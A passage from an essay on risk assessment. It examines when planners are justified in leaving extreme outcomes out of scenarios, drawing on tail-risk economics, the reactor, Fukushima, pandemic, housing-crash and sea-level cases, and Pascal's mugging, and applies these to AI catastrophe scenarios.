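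Later work left both economists with defensible positions. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a computer model of the climate and the economy. Its welfare estimates depended strongly on the tail, but the weight given to future generations could also matter. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about catastrophe than to the technical details. Nordhaus (2011) concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis is appropriate.

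For AI, the weaker version of the argument is more useful. Cutting off the tail at an arbitrary point can be a serious mistake even if the expected loss is finite.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

An estimate that a tail outcome is too improbable to add much to the total risk, even a fat-tailed total, is hard to trust. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain why in *Probing the Improbable*. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the chance assuming the report's argument is sound. The chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually much greater than one in a billion.

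Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report puts P(X | A) at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the overall probability is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility of a flawed argument.

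A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Well-qualified experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

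Particle colliders are a closer parallel to AI, because people feared that they might destroy the world and no past disaster could settle the question. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York state, put the annual risk from one kind of exotic matter below two in a billion. The argument took about 30 steps. Even if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, critics found a flaw in the safety case, though the corrected estimate was still tiny. The flaw was counting the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, when nobody would have been around to observe its destruction.

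Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would produce black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had worked on the safety case spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the probability is that low when the safety argument is sound, it adds practically nothing to the formula, and almost all the risk comes from the chance that the physics is wrong.

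The formula also covers outcomes that a panel calls impossible. Suppose a panel leaves an AI takeover out of its scenarios because AI will still need people to run its data centres in 2035, and treats this argument as conclusive. P(X | A) is then zero. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and a 2% chance of takeover if it is, the overall chance of a takeover is 0.2%, which may still be low enough for some purposes.

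The correction matters much less when the original estimate is high. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and makes the same allowance for error ends up at 4.7%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are "very far from tiny". The model-error argument is therefore mainly a challenge to people who dismiss AI catastrophe, and does little to help someone choose between 5% and 20%.

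The main weakness of Ord and colleagues' argument is its reliance on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning behind an estimate fails. They admit that people have very little idea what this number should be for the Large Hadron Collider. A reader who chose one in a billion instead of one in 1,000 would leave the report's estimate almost unchanged. Their argument shows that a tiny estimate needs more support, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. It also doesn't settle the separate question of whether people should act on tiny probabilities.

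Independent arguments can make a low estimate more trustworthy. The safety case for black holes had three parts. Physicists argued first that any black holes would decay almost immediately. Second, black holes that did not decay would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones if they could exist. Third, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If a panel had two independent reasons for excluding an AI takeover, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%.

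### Do people add back what is missing?

An incomplete list would do less harm if readers allowed for the gaps. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment on this using a fault tree, a diagram that groups the ways something can go wrong into branches. The tree covered reasons a car might fail to start, and students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch.

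The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that 93 students saw this version, while two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. If the smaller groups had fully allowed for the missing branches, their figure for "all other problems" would have been higher than the first group's by the total that the first group gave to those branches. The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years of experience.

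| People and missing branches | "All other problems" with the full tree | With branches missing | If people had fully allowed for them | Share of the gap they made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

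Slovic and colleagues seem too harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics compensated for more than twice as much of the omission as students who saw the same tree. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shorter one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not allow for everything.

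In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower total probability that a car would fail to start. A similar effect in AI risk assessment would be more serious than misjudging the relative importance of different risks, because readers of an incomplete list would think AI was safer overall.

This may happen because people fail to think of problems that the diagram doesn't mention, are unsure which problems belong under "other", or trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found that the main reason was that people failed to think of the missing problems. Uncertainty about the categories also contributed, but trust in the diagram did not.

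*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes instead that people start by giving every category on a list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. In the car experiment, equal shares would be about 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, so removing branches would raise the figure for "all other problems" a little, but not enough to cover what was removed. A replication of a related experiment, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the general effect but found that it depended on context more than expected.

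This second explanation is a warning for people who want to include more extreme outcomes. Suppose a list of AI risks has four rows: fraud, cyberattacks, accidents and loss of control. If someone splits loss of control into three rows, each for a different route to it, readers may give it a higher total probability even though they have learned nothing new.

The car experiment is only indirect evidence about AI. Most people know something about why cars won't start, and the researchers gave them a row for any other cause. Scenario sets usually have no such row, so readers get even less of a reminder that something might be missing.

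### When leaving out the tail is harmless

A wrong estimate does no harm if the best decision is the same with and without the tail. The decision depends on how much the tail changes the difference in expected loss between the options, rather than the total. Nordhaus pointed out that the dismal theorem includes no policies. He argued that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy, however large the expected loss.

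Suppose a government uses AI to decide welfare claims and must choose whether staff should check the decisions. Without checks, mistakes cost £20 million a year. Checks cost £5 million a year and reduce the cost of mistakes to £8 million, so the total is £13 million and the government should introduce them. Now add a 0.1% annual chance of an unrelated AI catastrophe that costs £1 trillion. This raises the expected loss by £1 billion a year, to £1,020 million without checks and £1,013 million with them. The original estimates were far too low, but the checks still save £7 million a year and remain the better choice.

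Leaving out the tail would be harmful in the power grid example. Suppose the government could install backup controls for £8 million that let engineers run the grid without AI. These would cut the chance of the £1 billion failure from 3% to 1.5%, but would not affect the ordinary mistakes.

| | Without backup controls | With backup controls | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big failure left out | £10 million | £18 million | No controls |
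| Big failure included | £39.7 million | £32.9 million | Install them |

The controls are worth buying if the chance of failure is above about 1.6%, so government officials only need to judge whether the chance is higher than that. Experts who disagree about whether it is 3% or 10% can still agree that the controls are worth buying.

Including one extreme outcome but not another can be worse than including neither. Suppose the backup controls also gave hackers a new way into the grid, adding one percentage point to the chance of the same £1 billion failure. The expected cost with the controls would rise to £42.8 million, so the government should not install them. An analyst who considered only the AI failure would recommend installing them, while one who ignored both dangers would correctly advise against it, but only by luck. The same problem could arise with a pause in AI development, which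 might reduce the risk of losing control of AI but let a hostile state take the lead.

To find out whether leaving out the tail is harmless, someone has to estimate the risk with the tail included at least once, even if only with rough numbers. This is practical for a team with one decision to make, but much harder for an office such as GO-Science, which publishes one set of scenarios for many departments and can't know every decision they will use it for. Scenarios without a catastrophe would be safe for the team choosing how to check benefit claims but not for the team responsible for the power grid.

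## When has an outcome that planners excluded gone on to happen?

American regulators left reactor meltdowns out of their environmental reviews, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant put off preparing for a large tsunami, and British officials planned for no pandemic except influenza. A meltdown, a large tsunami and a pandemic not caused by influenza all went on to happen. In each case somebody had pointed out the gap beforehand, but people still disagree about how much harm could have been avoided. The American housing crash and the 2007 projections of sea-level rise involved different kinds of failure. Analysts at one bank considered a crash but gave it a low probability, and climate scientists left out a process they could not yet model.

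### Class 9 reactor accidents

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, proposed nine classes of accident, from trivial to very serious, to determine how environmental impact statements for new plants should cover them. Class 8 contained the "design basis" accidents, the worst that engineers had to design a plant's safety systems to handle. Class 9 contained anything worse, such as a chain of failures that melts the reactor core.

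Companies applying for a licence had to assess the effects of accidents in classes 2 to 8. They could skip Class 1 accidents because they were trivial, and Class 9 accidents because the AEC considered their probability "so small that their environmental risk is extremely low". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, quoted the rule and gave its history in *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1980).

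The AEC had not calculated the expected loss from Class 9 accidents, though its rule looks like the result of such a calculation, in which a tiny probability outweighs a severe consequence. Critics complained at the time that the AEC gave no analysis showing these accidents were improbable enough to ignore. The AEC never made the rule final, but nearly all environmental statements followed it for more than eight years.

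The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, gave the first detailed estimate and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also implied that Class 9 accidents made up most of the accident risk, so the rule had excluded most of the risk from assessment. In 1978 a review group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that its margins of error were much too narrow.

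NRC staff made a few exceptions, including one for a proposed floating nuclear plant. They thought a core melt was about as likely there as on land, but worried that the molten core would fall into the water and spread contamination. They were willing to study a very improbable accident if its consequences seemed bad enough, which the general rule did not allow.

According to the NRC's *Item A-33*, a summary of the issue, accident reviews for ordinary plants since 1971 had "uniformly" found very low risks. That is weak evidence of safety, since applicants did not have to study the accidents that contributed most to the risk.

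On 26 December 1978, a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's approval of a nuclear plant in Florida. Environmental Law Reporter's *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979) records that the judges relied on earlier rulings that accepted the exclusion of Class 9 accidents. Three months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

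The accident involved more failures than the design basis allowed for, so it belonged in Class 9. However, the containment building held most of the radioactive material, and people nearby received very small doses. The accident was therefore stronger evidence against the AEC's claim about probability than against its claim about environmental harm.

One accident proves little, even about whether the probability estimate was right. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. The accident might have been bad luck, or the estimate might have been too low.

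In June 1980 the NRC withdrew the rule. Environmental statements then had to cover core melts and give about as much attention to consequences as to probabilities. NRC staff had argued in a paper for dropping the classes altogether, so that a more objective analysis would replace the ban on discussing a "vaguely defined" group of accidents.

Studying Class 9 accidents earlier would probably not have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, because writing an environmental statement does not train operators or fix valves. But it could have affected where companies built plants and how local officials planned evacuations, which mattered because well over 100,000 people left their homes.

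The NRC expected the new analyses to reach much the same conclusions as the old ones. Two of its commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, objected in a footnote that this expectation was "absolutely inconsistent" with an even-handed review of a position that had been wrong. Their objection was reasonable because the NRC was predicting the results of work that nobody had done. But in the same document the NRC told staff to look for unfinished plants that might need extra safety features, so it evidently thought some decisions could change.

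### The tsunami calculation at Fukushima

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) got permission to build the Fukushima Daiichi plant, it planned for a tsunami about 3.1 metres high. It put the main buildings of the first four reactors on ground 10 metres above the sea. The Supreme Court of Japan's *2021 (Ju) 342*, a 2022 judgment on whether the state owed compensation to people affected by the later accident, describes what happened.

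In February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers issued a method for calculating the tsunami that a nuclear plant should be able to withstand. The committee's members included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies. The method starts from the past tsunami that would have affected the site most, models the earthquake that caused it, and varies the details to find the worst case. It included no earthquake source in the deep trench off Fukushima. Justice Miura Mamoru, who dissented from the 2022 judgment, wrote that the method failed to account for places where no tsunami had started before.

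Five months later, a government committee of earthquake experts concluded instead that a large "tsunami earthquake", of about magnitude 8, could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. It put the chance of one somewhere along the whole trench at around 20% within 30 years, so the chance for the stretch nearest the plant was lower. In 2003 the committee rated its confidence in the estimate as "slightly low".

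In August 2002, the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO about the new assessment. TEPCO answered that no such earthquake had occurred off Fukushima in recorded history, and the regulator accepted its explanations. The records that the government committee used went back only to the 17th century, a short period for finding rare earthquakes.

In 2006 the regulator told power companies to recheck their plants against a new safety guide. TEPCO had a subsidiary calculate the tsunami height implied by the government assessment, and in about April 2008 it learned that the height could be up to 15.707 metres. TEPCO looked into countermeasures but then decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment further. While the research continued, TEPCO ran the reactors for almost three more years without such measures, which left the plant no better protected than if it had rejected the tsunami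 as impossible.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out its emergency power. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted.

The water around the buildings was up to 5.5 metres deep on ground 10 metres high, so it reached about 15.5 metres. The tsunami modelled in 2008 differed from the real one in important ways, so the close match in height makes the prediction look more accurate than it was.

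| | 2008 calculation | March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami magnitude | About 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Deepest water near the main buildings | About 2.6 m | About 5.5 m |
| Where the sea came onto the site of reactors 1 to 4 | Southeast | Southeast and east |

Because of these differences, the Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to pay compensation. The majority thought that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed to stop the calculated tsunami. In the majority's view, that wall would have been mainly on the southeast side, and so much water would have come in from the east that a similar accident could well have happened anyway.

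Miura thought TEPCO should also have made the rooms containing the emergency power equipment watertight. This would have been much quicker than building a seawall, and he thought engineers already knew how to do it. Even without such protection, the buildings kept out some of the water in 2011. A seawall would have reduced the flooding even if the tsunami had overtopped it.

The majority replied that before 2011 experts did not regard a seawall alone as insufficient. Miura answered that experts could hardly have discussed what else the plant needed when nobody had published the 15.7-metre calculation. This is a serious problem for judging exclusions afterwards, because when planners set an outcome aside, nobody works on how to deal with it, and the lack of such work then looks like evidence that nothing could have been done.

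Another member of the court, Justice Kusano Koichi, considered what would have happened if the smaller earthquake in the government assessment had come instead. He concluded that power from outside the plant would probably have survived and the reactors might well have avoided disaster, even with no new defences. He admitted he was horrified at how much the outcome depended on luck. He also thought the preparations TEPCO put off might not have been enough for the larger earthquake that did occur.

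The judges had to decide what TEPCO would probably have done under a government order, but a planner needs less certainty to justify a precaution. Watertight doors were cheap compared with the possible damage, and Miura gives good reasons to think they would have had a fair chance of working.

Japanese courts have also disagreed about whether TEPCO or the government could have foreseen the disaster. By the time of the Supreme Court's 2022 judgment, lower courts had ruled in 23 compensation cases and found both negligent in 12, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that some experts criticised the Supreme Court for clearing the government without examining the major issues.

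A month later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen (about $94 billion). The court said they could have prevented the disaster if they had taken the available scientific data more seriously (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*).

But in March 2025 the Supreme Court made final the acquittals of two former TEPCO executives in the only criminal case about the accident. Newsday reported that the court did not consider the 2002 assessment reliable enough for anyone at TEPCO to have predicted a tsunami of that size from it. In June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13 trillion yen award. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not strong enough to justify starting construction quickly.

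Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders who had sued, called the June ruling "logically flawed". He argued that, by this reasoning, nobody could ever be liable for neglecting safety, because earthquakes and tsunamis are still impossible to predict (IMPO, *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). In September 2026, the Osaka District Court rejected another claim against the state on the grounds that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, Xinhua).

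These rulings are about legal responsibility, and convicting someone of negligence requires stronger evidence than deciding to take a precaution. An official assessment with "slightly low" confidence may be too weak to support a criminal conviction but still strong enough to justify protecting a generator from flooding.

### A pandemic other than influenza

Before Covid, British officials based their emergency planning on a classified national risk assessment. The Cabinet Office compiled it, and the health department wrote the scenarios for infectious diseases. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from Britain's public inquiry into Covid, compares the two "reasonable worst-case" scenarios in three editions of the assessment.

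| Edition | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease | Other people harmed by the new disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

A scenario had to be "challenging yet plausible", meet a minimum likelihood and represent the consequences well enough for planning to enter the assessment. Officials assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic, so they saw no need to plan separately for another disease that might spread as widely.

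Planners took the figures for the other disease from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, which, like Covid, is caused by a coronavirus. In 2013 a committee of experts had described an outbreak on that scale as "likely" and "probable", and warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The health department nevertheless made an outbreak of that size its worst case, and the assessment gave readers a limit of about 200 deaths.

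Hallett rejected the argument that Covid was a "black swan", an event so far beyond experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Outbreaks of SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could spread among people and kill them. She thought officials should have assessed the risk of a new disease causing a pandemic, though she did not expect them to have predicted Covid itself.

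Covid appears on the death certificates of more than 200,000 people in Britain. That is over 1,000 times British planners' 2019 figure for deaths from a new disease, but less than a third of their figure for influenza. The planners had therefore considered a disaster far deadlier than Covid, but they had left out a particular kind of disease, and this affected what they prepared to do.

In the influenza scenario, officials treated mass illness and death as unavoidable and planned mainly to cope with them. In the scenario for a new disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would end the outbreak while it was still small. Neither scenario gave them a reason to build a system that could test and trace millions of people, which was needed once Covid spread widely.

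Planners had considered the effects of a disease but had not assessed the effects of a lockdown the government might impose in response. In 2022 a government board called this a significant gap, noting that the economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

Hallett concluded that better preparation might have avoided some of the harm to people and some of the financial cost, but did not estimate how much. South Korea's experience offers some support for this. It had a serious outbreak of MERS in 2015, improved its testing and tracing afterwards, and could test large numbers of people early in the Covid pandemic. But an actual outbreak probably influences a government more than a scenario does.

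Including a risk did not always lead Britain to prepare well for it. Successive risk assessments claimed that the health department had a national plan for SARS, but the inquiry asked for the plan and never received it. Influenza had been at the top of the list of risks since 2005, but the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid arrived. If the assessments had included another scenario, the government might have neglected the plan for that one too.

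Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. Her team lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios, and relied on building general capabilities that officials could adapt quickly. Experts across the West also agreed that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett accepts that it still is.

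This is a good defence against the complaint that officials failed to foresee Covid, but a weaker answer to Hallett's actual criticism. Adding a scenario for an equally widespread disease other than influenza would have exposed the gap without requiring the team to plan for everything. The general capabilities Hammond had in mind also needed to include large-scale testing and tracing.

The 2022 assessment included broader pandemic scenarios. In January 2025 a minister accepted the inquiry's call for a better approach to assessing risk and published a new public register (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 16th January 2025*, 2025). The UK government also says it has brought more outside challenge into the process.

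### A housing crash with a 5% probability

In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated how much investors would lose on a group of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit histories. The analysts' five scenarios, reproduced in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008), included a crash.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the loans |
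|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| No name | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

American house prices had not fallen nationwide since the Depression, but they had fallen in some regions, including Massachusetts around 1990. The analysts could use these regional declines to work out how falling prices would affect borrowers. Gerardi and colleagues found that the analysts understood this effect well and estimated the losses in a meltdown roughly correctly. The analysts also thought a meltdown was very unlikely, which may have been a mistake.

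House prices peaked in 2006 and fell by more than a quarter over the next six years, compared with a total fall of about 14% in the meltdown scenario. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008.

Including the meltdown raised the expected loss only slightly, from 5.4% to 6.0%. The lower figure scales up the probabilities of the other four scenarios to total 100%. If the analysts had given the meltdown a 50% chance and kept the other four in the same proportions, the expected loss would have been about 11.3%. The probability they chose therefore mattered far more than the decision to include the scenario.

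A single crash doesn't prove that the 5% probability was wrong, but the bank could have used the table without trusting its probabilities. The table showed that falling prices would lead to three times the losses in the base scenario, so anyone who read it could have asked whether the bank would survive. The analysts had estimated the losses on one group of loans, but not what would happen if many banks suffered such losses at once.

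This failure differed from those at Fukushima and in the British risk assessment, and it needs a different remedy. The people involved already had an extreme scenario but gave it little weight, so adding more would not have helped them.

### The ice missing from the 2007 sea-level range

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, projected that sea level in the 2090s would be 18 to 59 centimetres higher than at the end of the 20th century. The projection left out future rapid changes in how ice flows from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists could not yet model them reliably.

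Scientists already had evidence that ice flow could speed up. After the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up in 2002, the glaciers behind it accelerated, and several large glaciers in Greenland had also accelerated. The IPCC warned of the omission beside its projected range for sea-level rise. It estimated that faster ice flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper end if the flow increased in step with warming, and said it could not exclude larger values.

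A reader who saw only the range might still have wrongly concluded that scientists had become less worried, because the upper end of the previous projection, from 2001, was higher, at 88 centimetres. Much of the difference came from changes in how the IPCC calculated and presented the range.

By 2013, models of ice flow had improved enough for the IPCC to include it in its projections, and the range for sea level rise in the last two decades of the century became 26 to 82 centimetres. In 2021 the IPCC projected 28 to 101 centimetres by 2100 and warned that it could not rule out almost 2 metres with very high emissions. The dates and starting points differ slightly, so these ranges are not exactly comparable, but the upper end rose each time.

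The sea has not risen by any of these amounts, so this is not a case of an excluded extreme happening. The IPCC left out a mechanism that later research showed belonged in the main range. Before that research, in 2009, official British projections included a separate high scenario of up to 1.9 metres for testing flood defences, which was useful even though nobody could say how likely it was.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate Change Prediction* that climate scientists tend to make cautious estimates, preferring the less alarming prediction. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and used the West Antarctic ice sheet as one example. Scientists value restraint, scepticism and a lack of emotion, and an alarming claim can seem to violate all three even if the evidence supports it. Scientists may therefore demand more proof for a dramatic result than for a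 mild one.

As evidence, Brysse and colleagues cited studies finding that IPCC reports had underestimated some important effects of warming. They acknowledged that overestimates had also occurred, though less often. Their other main example was the loss of ozone over the Arctic.

The sea-level range fits this account, but a simpler explanation is that scientists left out ice flow because they lacked a good model of it. Telling the two explanations apart would require looking at many omissions, not just a few examples that Brysse and colleagues chose because they fit the idea. If scientists leave out whatever they can't model, they should omit reassuring processes about as often as alarming ones, unless the alarming ones are harder to model, whereas if they dislike drama, most of the omissions should make the future look milder.

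Someone who knows that a projection leaves out a process can look for a rough estimate of that process's effect, as the British planners did. A general preference for mild conclusions is much harder to correct for, because it could affect every judgement in a report and nobody would have written it down.

### Why planners left these outcomes out

Planners most often excluded outcomes because they considered them improbable, even when nobody had a good estimate of the probability. The AEC called Class 9 accidents too unlikely to discuss, four years before it had a detailed study of them. British officials required a minimum likelihood for each scenario, although their own experts could not say how likely a larger outbreak was. The Government Office for Science later left superintelligence out of its main AI scenarios, saying it was not likely by 2030.

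Planners also relied heavily on precedent. The Society of Civil Engineers put no earthquake source in the trench off Fukushima, and the British health department used the SARS outbreak as its upper limit. A past event shows that something can happen, but it is little guide to how much worse the next one could be, especially when records are short.

Planners sometimes use one kind of event to represent a whole group. British officials used influenza to represent all pandemics, and the AEC used design-basis accidents to represent all serious reactor accidents. This saves work, and it is reasonable if the same preparations would help with every event in the group. It failed in Britain because Covid required something the influenza plan did not include.

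Planners left out other outcomes because they had no estimates for them. The IPCC could not model rapid ice flow, so it left the effect out of its range. British officials had no estimate for a larger outbreak of a new disease, so they used the estimate for a smaller one. TEPCO did have an estimate, but delayed action while it asked for more research. All three had reasons to doubt the evidence, but uncertainty about how severe an outcome might be does not justify planning for a mild one.

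These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they don't show how often such rules fail. Suppose planners exclude 1,000 outcomes. Whether ten of them happen or 200, an author could choose five and write much the same account, even though the failure rate is 20 times higher in the second case.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. After a disaster, investigators search for people who warned of it, and they usually find some. Nobody investigates disasters that didn't happen, so equally worrying warnings about them stay in the files. Shell's planners became famous for taking the 1973 oil shock seriously, but a fair measure of any exclusion rule should also count the extreme outcomes that planners rightly dismissed.

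## When is it right to leave an extreme outcome out?

A team can reasonably leave out an extreme outcome if including it would not change the decision at hand, or if readers would mistake it for a forecast. Two other common reasons, that the outcome is too unlikely and that many past predictions of extremes have failed, are weaker for AI. Most published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are well above the levels at which philosophers have proposed ignoring a risk, and unreliable estimates do not make the risk small. As for the failed predictions, people may have prevented some of the disasters by preparing for them.

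### Will anyone use a scenario they find incredible?

A scenario that officials dismiss does no good, and it may discredit the rest of the set. Wack made this judgement as a practitioner at Shell, where he included a "surprise-free" scenario so that managers would not reject the whole exercise. To test it properly, researchers would give similar groups of officials the same scenarios, add a catastrophe for only some of the groups, and compare what the groups did. The closest evidence is research on how ordinary people react to frightening messages.

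Frightening messages can backfire. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) found that people with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading an article with a dire ending, but not after reading one that ended with possible solutions. However, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015), which combined the results of 127 papers, found that frightening messages generally did change attitudes and behaviour as intended, and worked better when they told people what to do. If officials react in the same way, a team could make a catastrophe scenario more useful by adding decisions that the reader could take.

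The second part of the usefulness argument is that attention is limited. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that resources spent on one possible future are unavailable for another, or for a present problem, but they don't measure this. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

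The argument for leaving out an extreme outcome to make room for other risks is much stronger for a workshop with a crowded agenda than for public debate. People can worry about two risks at once more easily than a small team can analyse both, and a workshop that spends its afternoon on superintelligence has less time for fraud. The argument is also stronger when another team already covers the extreme outcome, but the outcome will go unanalysed if every team assumes that another is covering it.

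In September 2026, several employees of the AI company Anthropic said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) describes a "tsunami of media attention" in response. Newport, a computer scientist, thinks AI companies cannot build superintelligence and that many key inventions would have to come first. An official who had read both the employees and Newport might still not know whether to plan for a catastrophe. With a scenario that set out the steps to the disaster, the official could at least see which steps Newport disputes.

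A team can leave an outcome out because its readers would not find it useful, but that is not a reason to call the outcome implausible. A team that drops a catastrophe for this reason should tell its readers, as GO-Science did when it left benign futures out of its 2023 AI scenarios.

### Pascal's mugging

Another argument for exclusion is that an extremely improbable outcome can determine a decision based on expected value if the outcome would be good or bad enough. Philosophers illustrate this problem with a case called Pascal's mugging. In the version in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to reward you on an enormous scale. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

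Kosonen compares two charities in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. Charity A will certainly save one life. Charity Z has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives, so it saves ten lives in expectation. Someone who maximises expected value must choose Z, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is always better than a certain modest benefit. This view has even stranger consequences if infinitely good outcomes are possible. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* points out that any chance of one would then outweigh every finite benefit.

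The same reasoning could lead a government to spend its whole budget on an AI disaster that is almost impossible. A simple way to avoid this is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 to solve a puzzle about a gambling game with an infinite expected prize. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) defends a modern version, in which people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds the weaker view that ignoring them is rational but not required.

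The probability below which an outcome can be ignored is hard to choose. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly a middle-aged man's chance of dying within a day. Buffon thought such a man would not worry about that risk. The mathematician Condorcet suggested one in 144,768. Monton's figure is about one in two quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵).

Any probability threshold also lets people ignore a large risk by dividing it into small ones. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries an eight in a million chance of injury. Someone who ignored chances below one in 10,000 would never look, but crossing one road a day for 50 years would give them about a 14% chance of injury. Similarly, an analyst could divide AI catastrophe into a million separate routes, each with a one in ten million chance. If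 only one of them could happen, their combined chance would be 10%, yet an analyst with the same threshold would ignore every one.

Setting a probability to zero can also distort decisions that don't involve vast stakes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that excluding a possibility affects every choice to which that possibility is relevant. For example, officials who excluded an AI takeover would refuse to spend even £1 on a precaution that worked only against one.

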